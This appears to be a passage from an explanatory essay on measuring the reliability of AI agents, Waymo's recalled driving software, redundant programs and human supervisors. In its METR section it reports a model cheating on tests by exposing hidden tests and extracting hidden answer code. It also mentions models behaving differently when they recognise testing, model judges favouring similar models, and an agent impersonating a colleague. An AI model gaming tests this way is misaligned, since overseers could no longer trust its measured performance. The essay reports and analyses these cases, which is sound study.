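- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results.

One of their two benchmarks was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other was τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

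One measure of how consistent an agent's outcomes are on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five.

The 15 models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over that period, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although the newer models were substantially more accurate. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their results better. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with simulated tool failures, but many did worse when the testers reworded a request without changing its meaning. That is worrying because real users word their requests in many different ways.

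Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the overall score is an equally weighted average that other researchers might construct differently. The gap between accuracy and consistency must also disappear at perfect accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent.

Tests of newer models still show a large gap between how often they succeed in at least one of several runs and how often they succeed in all of them. If an agent completes a task with probability p on each independent run, it succeeds at least once in k runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and in all k runs with probability pᵏ. For p = 0.9 and k = 5, these probabilities are 99.999% and 59%.

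In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 507 simulated business tasks 20 times. The tasks included changing a booking and processing a refund. The table shows results for two commercial models, Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), and two open-weight models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model | Average success per run | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
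|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra succeeded in every run on more than two and a half times as many tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, but on about 78% of them it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

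Claude Opus 5 completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, that figure would be only about 0.03%. Its failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which a company could assign to people. Running several copies of the model and comparing their answers may help less, because copies of one model tend to fail together.

Twenty successes are also weak evidence by the standards of safety engineering. Under the zero-failure rule, they support only the claim that the agent fails at that task no more than 14% of the time.

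Other tests show similar gaps. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), Wan, Nourian and colleagues at the software company Postman gave 19 models tasks that require a series of requests to other programs. The models' scores for succeeding at least once in five runs differed by at most seven percentage points, but their scores for succeeding in all five differed by up to 44. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), many coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when they had to succeed in all three runs instead of at least one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Sonnet model completed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

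The best model depends on whether the user can check several attempts. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of difficult programming work, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, against 9 for Opus 5.5. A developer who can run an agent five times and keep the best program would do better with Opus 5.5, while a hospital that has to act on the first answer would value Astra's consistency more.

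### Errors over many steps

Agents often work through long sequences of steps in which one mistake can ruin the result. In a common calculation that Alenezi gives, an agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right completes 20 independent steps correctly with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

If errors at different steps are not independent, an average success rate of 95% per step is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 95% for whole runs. The other 95% of runs would succeed if all the errors fell in the same 5%, but none would succeed if every run contained exactly one error.

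Real errors tend to cluster, partly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 91% on the other half. The average is 95%, but the agent completes 48% of its 20-step tasks, compared with 36% if it got 95% of steps right on every task.

For a given average error rate per step, errors that cluster in the same runs leave more runs free of errors, which raises the success rate above the calculated 36%. Alenezi instead calls the 36% an upper bound, because errors are often correlated and can cascade. The figure can still be too high if testers measured each step separately and the agent does worse late in a long task.

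Agents can also recover from errors. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and it completes all 20 steps 60% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it completes all 20 steps 90% of the time.

In tests by Wan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of subtasks individually. If failures were independent, it would have completed about 35% of chains of 20 subtasks, but it completed 72.7%. Across the models, success on these chains was 33 percentage points higher than independence would imply.

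Part of that difference comes from the grading. The grader checks only the final result and the earlier results that later work depends on, so a run can pass without completing all 20 subtasks. Successful runs made a median of 14 requests. The comparison shows that the simple calculation is wrong for this benchmark, but not how much of the difference comes from agents repairing their mistakes.

Evidence from failed runs is less encouraging. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

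Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. The original error typically occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something later contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover and succeed. The researchers also used a language model to classify the errors, so the percentages depend on its accuracy.

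An early error can also make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines failed runs and estimates that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the independence of errors a useful starting assumption that experiments haven't confirmed. According to the survey, long runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. For a hospital, this could mean fewer bad runs than the simple calculation predicts, but many wrong doses in each.

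### Who decides what counts as a failure

The measured failure rate also depends on the scoring rules. Wan and colleagues pass a run only if the agent leaves the records in the correct state and reports the correct answer. On the 20-subtask chains, after they excluded tasks that no model passed, 74% of runs met both conditions. In 77% of the failed runs, the agent left the records correct and made an error only in the final report. A company that cares only about the records could count those runs as successes and report a success rate of about 94%.

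A measured failure rate also depends on whether blocked runs count as failures. Wan and colleagues tested one more model but left it out of the ranking because a safety filter had blocked 87.8% of its runs. The model passed 90.9% of the runs that went ahead, but its success rate is about 11% if blocked runs count as failures.

The choice made an even larger difference when METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

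| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding those runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures makes sense for a user who needs the work done honestly, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so testers can influence the result before scoring begins.

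Nor does a good test record predict performance in use if a system behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

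## Design errors that every copy shares

American drivers must stop for a school bus whose red lights are flashing and wait until it has pulled in its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for such buses but then drove past them too soon. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed that December with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars' software included features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features are sensible when a bus needs to pull out, but the software in a car waiting at a stop arm could classify the car as an obstruction and drive on to clear the way.

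Earlier versions had the same features without this result. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and the software began to treat waiting cars as blocking the school bus. Waymo's description is consistent with a missing requirement that waiting for a stop arm take priority over not blocking a bus. The gap had no visible effect until another part of the program changed. Waymo reported 3,067 affected vehicles and said that 100% of them had the defect.

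Designers can leave the same kind of gap in a system that learns from examples. A team that overlooks weights recorded in pounds will collect no examples of them, so nothing in training will penalise the dosing program for misreading them. Every hospital then installs the same trained program.

### Where serious faults begin

Robyn Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, examined 387 software errors that testers had found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft arose mainly because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because developers had misunderstood how the software connected to the rest of the system. Coding errors inside a single module were rare.

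Lutz's errors all came from integration and system testing, after engineers had begun putting the parts together. Earlier tests of each module had presumably caught many of the coding slips, so the study is better evidence of which errors survive longest than of which ones programmers make most often. *Out of Control*, the Health and Safety Executive's study of 34 incidents, attributed 44% to specification, the largest single cause. The agency concluded that people could have anticipated most of the defects by looking for hazards systematically. Both studies have small samples and predate systems that learn from data, but both point to specification as a major source of errors.

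### Redundancy and its weak point

Engineers protect equipment against random faults by duplicating it. If each of two pumps fails on one demand in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. With three computers, a majority vote gives the correct output even if any one of them fails. Designers use such redundancy to build very reliable systems from less reliable parts, but Butler and Finelli point out that both the design and the calculation depend on the assumption that failures are independent.

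Copies of a program share its design errors, so they can fail together. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two identical units for measuring its motion, one of them a spare. Both ran software from the slower Ariane 4. According to the inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, the new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The spare shut down first, and the active unit followed less than a tenth of a second later for the same reason. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

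To guard against shared design errors, engineers can use N-version programming, in which different teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote. This relies on the programs failing independently, which Butler and Finelli argue nobody can verify, at least for failure rates as low as one in a billion. Showing by testing that two programs fail together that rarely would take as long as showing that one program fails that rarely.

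### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), at failure rates high enough to measure. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing it with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million randomly generated inputs.

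The 27 programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 answered more than 99.9% of the inputs correctly. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with far more than 99% confidence.

The published counts also allow an estimate of what redundancy would have achieved:

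| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, both failing | 13 | 0.36 |
| Three programs, at least two failing | 37 | 1.1 |

A vote among three programs would therefore have failed about 19 times less often than the average single program. An engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have predicted an improvement more than 30 times larger.

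Some of the joint failures occurred because programmers independently made the same mistake. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. These comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but they can give different answers once a computer rounds the numbers. Other joint failures came from unrelated mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs, so counting the faults that two programs share can understate how often they fail together.

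### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already shown in 1985, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, that programs written separately do not fail independently. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on x. The probability that one program fails on an input drawn from the operational profile is then the mean difficulty, E[θ].

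Now take two programs from teams that had no contact. On any particular input x the chances multiply, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²]. The variance of a quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, and therefore

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So if some inputs are harder than others, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams worked in complete isolation.

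Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and a program fails on these with probability 0.1 and never fails on the rest. Its average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³, so if two such programs failed independently, both would fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. A failure by the first program is evidence that the input is hard, and the second program fails on one hard input in ten. At 2,000 doses a day, a hospital using both programs would have them fail on the same dose about once every five days, compared with about once every 500 days under independence. Adding a third program would lower the rate of all three failing only to 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁹ under independence.

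Two copies of the same program share every design error. If the program's output depends only on its input, both copies fail on the same inputs, so the rate at which both fail together equals the failure rate of a single copy.

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the result to teams that are required to use different methods, such as different algorithms. An input can then be harder for one method than for the other, and the covariance of the two methods' difficulties replaces the variance. Covariance can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independence predicts. This happens, for example, if one method fails mostly on premature babies and the other mostly on very heavy adults. Choosing methods with different weaknesses is therefore more useful than just keeping the teams apart, but it requires knowing what the weaknesses are.

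### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had pioneered N-version programming, criticized the 1986 experiment. They objected that the programmers were students, that the development process was looser than the method requires, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight and Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the published descriptions of the method, and that other experiments had also found programs failing together. They had claimed only that nobody could assume the versions failed independently when calculating their reliability, not that multiple versions were useless.

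The criticisms are reasonable about the size of the effect. Better programmers and heavier testing would have removed many of the faults, and the multiplier of more than 30 comes from one small problem with randomly generated inputs. The criticisms are weaker against the main finding, that the programs failed together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee's argument assumes only that some inputs remain harder than others, and more careful work is unlikely to make all inputs equally hard. A later NASA experiment, in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs to manage an aircraft's motion sensors, also found excess joint failures.

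### Shared errors among language models

Developers now often use one language model to check another, or have several vote, but models can share errors even when they come from competing companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested for this using results from more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

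That figure is more worrying for a majority vote than the rate of joint failure alone. If two of three models give the same wrong answer, they outvote the third. If their wrong answers differ, the disagreement is visible and a person can investigate it.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a different measure and also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. In the same study, models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. A company that replaces both its working model and its checker with stronger ones may therefore get fewer errors but a less independent check.

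Errors in the answer keys may account for some of the similarity. If a key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly are marked wrong for giving the same answer, and this affects the most accurate models most. Wrong keys can't explain why models from one company are especially alike, or why models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Pan and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 in which the failures of agents running on the same model were too strongly correlated to justify multiplying the agents' reliabilities. The earlier results for Claude Opus 5 allow a rough check. It failed a third of its runs, so if runs were independent, two would both fail 11% of the time. But all its failures fell on about half of the tasks, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives a 20% or higher chance that two runs of the same task both fail.

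### Whether the school-bus repair worked

One advantage of a fault that every copy shares is that the same repair can be applied to all of them. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus behaviour in October 2025, and the company installed new software on the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, far faster than it could have retrained three thousand human drivers.

By then the problem was public, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passes. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. The district replied that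 five more incidents had happened in November. Installation wasn't finished until November 17, so the cars involved may or may not have had the new software.

A later case clearly happened after the November repair, but its cause is no clearer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, gives this preliminary account. Five human drivers passed the same bus, and nobody was hurt. The November repair concerned the order of two duties in the software and would not have prevented this kind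 of error.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

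Neither statement shows whether the repair worked. The first known incident was on 22 September 2025, about eight weeks before the repair was complete, and the query came nearly a year after the repair. If the cars drove 2 million miles a week before the repair and an average of 3 million afterwards, they covered about nine times the distance in the later period. Under these assumptions, the table shows what different shares of incidents after the repair would mean.

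| Share of incidents after the repair | Incidents per mile, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 55% | 87% lower |
| 75% | 68% lower |
| 90% | 4% lower |

All three rows are compatible with a "majority". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total count is hidden in the public documents, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth. Publicity may also have led people to report more incidents after the repair, and school holidays reduced the number of buses the cars met.

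Waymo's figure has a different weakness. A car gets a citation only if somebody sees the violation and pursues it. The first known incident, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, led to no citation. Eight months without citations is encouraging, but to estimate a failure rate, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met and how many they passed.

### Closed freeway lanes

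Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote, one car in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction.

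The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, since in both cases the software put a rule that is reasonable on its own ahead of one that should have come first.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. The cars started returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the new software.

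The incursions resumed in the autumn. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, citing Waymo's later recall filing, reports in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* that eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November. Nobody was hurt in any of the 11 cases.

A spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles dated the incident with three cars to 5 November, according to Kelety (2026) of the Associated Press. Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November. If the filing's later date is right, the three cars drove into the construction zone after that precaution as well as after the June repair.

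On 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. It also cited a car that tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department stressed that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective action. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other cities, but its cars kept running on surface streets.

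Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the next day that the company was still working on the remedy.

The other recall followed a crash in May. A car had stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction cleared, the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had recognised the officer's signal but did not keep applying it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

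The autumn incursions show that the June repair did not remove the fault, or that a similar one remained. The repair may still have helped, since the cars may have met more closures after Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin in September, and the repair may have prevented other incursions that nobody counted. Miles driven are a poor measure of whether the next repair works. By the zero-failure rule, a claim that the cars enter at most one closed lane in a thousand would need about 3,000 closures, in varied layouts, without an incursion.

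### A low crash rate with a repeatable fault

Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling when California imposed the ban, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The low rate is compatible with the ban because neither the 11 autumn incursions nor the school-bus passes in the first recall caused a collision, so none of them added to the crash rate.

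Even a fault that injures people can have almost no effect on the average injury rate. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally pass a school bus once in a million miles, which is close to the rate of citations in autumn 2025, and one such pass in a thousand injures a child. The fault would then cause one injury per billion miles. The cars are in about 675 injury crashes per billion miles, so it would raise the total by roughly 0.15%. The chance of no such injury in the 271 million miles on record would be 76%. An assessor who looked only at crashes would see nothing wrong, even if the cars were passing a substantial share of the stopped buses they met.

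Shared software also makes failures cluster. Suppose a hundred cars approach a closed lane each night, with an average 1% chance of entering it. If the cars have human drivers who err independently, one enters on a typical night, and ten or more enter on fewer than one night in ten million. If the cars instead share software that misreads one closure layout in a hundred, none enter on most nights, but all hundred enter on a night with that layout. The average is the same, but road workers are in far more danger on that night than on any night with human drivers. The seven cars on 18 May were a small cluster of this kind.

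Waymo can fairly reply that fewer people are hurt overall, and a passenger choosing how to cross a city has good reason to care about that. The average is less relevant to a worker behind the cones or a child crossing to a bus, because the fault concentrates the risk on them. But a repeatable fault is easier to guard against than scattered human lapses, as long as someone can identify when it occurs. California could keep the cars away from freeway construction by banning them from freeways, while still letting them carry passengers on other streets.

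## Errors by operators and human supervisors

When nobody can predict where a system will fail, its owner often appoints a person to watch it. Safety then depends partly on how often that person makes mistakes, and engineers have methods for estimating this too.

### Putting a number on human error

A human error probability is the estimated chance that a person performs a given task wrongly. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), commissioned by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, identifies 17 methods for estimating it that might be useful in hazardous industries. One of the quickest is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the engineer Jerry Williams introduced in 1985.

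An assessor first matches the task to one of nine general types, each with a base error rate. The assessor then picks out the adverse conditions that apply, from a list of 38. Each condition has a maximum effect, which is the most it could multiply the error rate. Finally, the assessor judges what share of that maximum applies, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the base rate by the following factor for each condition:

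(maximum effect − 1) × share + 1

Suppose a pharmacist checks the dosing program's suggestions. This might count as a routine, highly practised and rapid task, which has a base error rate of 0.02. Having too little time to notice and correct errors can multiply that rate by up to 11. If the assessor judges that a fifth of this effect applies, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3, and the pharmacist's error probability is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06.

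Several conditions together can greatly raise the estimated probability of error. In Bell and Holroyd's example, an inexperienced worker has to follow a procedure that contradicts an earlier one, and also underestimates the risk. Multiplying the base rate of 0.003 by the factors for these three conditions (1.8, 6 and 3.4) gives 0.11.

The assessor has to judge both the task type and the share. Another assessor might decide that the pharmacist is doing a simple task with scant attention (base rate 0.09), or following a procedure with some checking (0.003). With the same time pressure, the estimate would be 0.27 or 0.009, a thirtyfold difference. Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors can reach very different figures for one task, and that an adverse condition can be counted twice because some task descriptions already include one. "Scant attention", for example, may be a result of the time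 pressure.

Researchers have tried to improve experts' judgments of how strongly each condition affects a task. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, asked experts to make this judgment for switching off a power line and to say how sure they were, then combined the two answers mathematically. This shows the experts' doubts but adds no observations of how often workers make the error.

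There is more evidence for the multipliers, but it is uneven. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, searched about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 with usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, either because new evidence supported them or, a much weaker reason, because nothing contradicted them. They raised the maximum effect of inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3. They also added two conditions, distraction (maximum effect 4) and time of day (maximum effect 2.4). Applied in full, the time-of-day factor would raise the pharmacist's error probability from 0.06 in the late afternoon to about 0.14 at 3 a.m. Williams was reviewing his own method, so an independent review would be more convincing.

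### When a second person checks

Two pharmacists who each miss 6% of wrong doses will together miss 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36%, only if their misses are independent. The second pharmacist may work under the same time pressure as the first, read the same confusing screen, or assume that the first checked carefully, any of which could make both miss the same wrong dose.

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is an older and more detailed method, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the American nuclear industry. It includes a rule for estimating how likely a second action is to fail after a first has failed. The assessor chooses one of five levels of dependence, based on how closely the two actions are related in purpose, place and time. The rule then calculates the probability from that level and k, the probability that the second action fails on its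 own. The table applies the rule to two pharmacists who each miss 6% of wrong doses.

| Dependence | Chance that the second fails after the first has | With k = 0.06 | Wrong doses that both miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 6% | 36 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 11% | 64 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 19% | 117 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 53% | 318 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 600 |

With high dependence, the second pharmacist catches a little under half of what the first one misses. Even with low dependence, the second person's chance of failing is at least 5%, however careful they are, so the rule makes it hard to claim that several mediocre checks add up to a nearly perfect one.

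Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook gave no documented basis for the percentages behind the rule and recommended revising them once data became available. Engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park estimated the degree of dependence from the errors of students starting up a simulated nuclear reactor. Their estimates for the eight pairs of actions they list as examples ranged from 20% to 100%, while THERP's low, moderate and high levels correspond to 5%, 14% and 50%. This suggests that THERP's lower levels may understate dependence, but each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 students, of whom one or two failed at both actions. One of the 100% figures depends on a single student. The experiment also followed each student through successive actions, so it doesn't measure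 how well a second person checks the first.

### How accurate the estimates are

In 1997 Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested HEART, THERP and a faster screening method called JHEDI. Thirty assessors, ten for each method, estimated the error probabilities of 30 tasks for which the researchers knew the true values. Bell and Holroyd report that the estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true values, that no method was clearly best, and that assessors could have used all three more consistently.

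*Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, a study of medication errors that used HEART, gives the precision in Kirwan's test as 60% to 87%, with an average of 72%. Kirwan's team counted an estimate as precise if it was within a factor of ten of the true value, so an estimate of 0.06 would count if the true value were between 0.006 and 0.6. More than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten. Estimates with this precision are good enough to decide which of a hospital's tasks needs redesigning first, but too rough to show that a pharmacist's check brings a failure rate below a fixed limit.

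A later study, published by the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, compared the predictions of several methods with what crews did in a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Organisations from ten countries took part. Bell and Williams cite it among the validation studies in which HEART's estimates broadly agreed with known data. However, crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, while people watching a dependable system usually don't.

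### A supervisor for an unreliable system

Suppose the dosing program gets one dose in a thousand wrong, and the pharmacist who approves its suggestions misses one in ten of those errors. A maker might claim that only one dose in 10,000 is wrong when it reaches a patient, because 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. At 2,000 doses a day, that would be one wrong dose every five days.

The calculation is correct only if 0.1 is the pharmacist's miss rate on the errors the program actually makes. In full,

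P(wrong dose reaches patient) = P(program is wrong) × P(pharmacist misses it, given that the program is wrong)

A hospital might have measured the pharmacist's miss rate of 0.1 by planting errors in routine prescriptions. But the program may go wrong mainly with unusual patients, such as premature babies, whose doses are also harder for a pharmacist to judge. If she misses half of those errors, the combined rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one wrong dose a day. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for two programs that tend to fail on the same inputs. THERP's rule gives a similar range for the program and pharmacist together, from 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for moderate dependence to 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ for high dependence.

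The pharmacist can also do harm by changing correct doses. With a miss rate of 0.1, she catches 1.8 of the program's two wrong doses a day. If she also wrongly changes one correct dose in a thousand, she adds two new errors a day, and patients get 2.2 wrong doses a day instead of 2. Showing that a supervisor improves safety therefore requires both the miss rate and the rate at which she wrongly changes correct doses.

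### Bainbridge's ironies

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining human part harder. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable. But designers make errors too, and they leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate.

When a system is automated, the operator's remaining job is usually to watch it and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skills and an up-to-date picture of what is happening. Operators get both by doing the work, so their skills fade when the machine does it. They also have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, and they may have little time to understand it.

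People are also poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies from the 1940s in which even motivated people could not watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. If a company installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator may be unable to tell whether a particular decision is right.

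Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A hospital that buys a better dosing program would probably do the opposite and cut the pharmacists' training. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft. Her paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but later experiments have tested parts of it.

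### Missing rare errors

For "Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches" (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

At these miss rates, in a thousand images, people would miss 35 of the 500 tools in the first case and 3 of the 10 in the second. Tools were 50 times rarer in the second case, but missed tools were only about 12 times rarer. Similarly, a dosing program that made fewer errors would still reduce the number of wrong doses that get past the pharmacist, but by less than if the pharmacist kept missing the same share of them.

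Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that people missed many rare targets because they had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, in "Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search" (2007), the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues then allowed corrections in searches of more realistic luggage, where it was hard to tell whether a tool was present, and people still missed rare targets more often than common ones. An undo button may therefore help a pharmacist who presses "approve" by reflex, but not one who has failed to see that the dose is wrong.

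Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 breast cancer cases and 50 healthy ones to the ordinary work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. In their 2013 paper, "If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It", they report that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there and 12% of the same cancers in a test where half of the cases were positive. A test with many errors can therefore greatly underestimate how often a supervisor misses errors in daily work, where they are rare.

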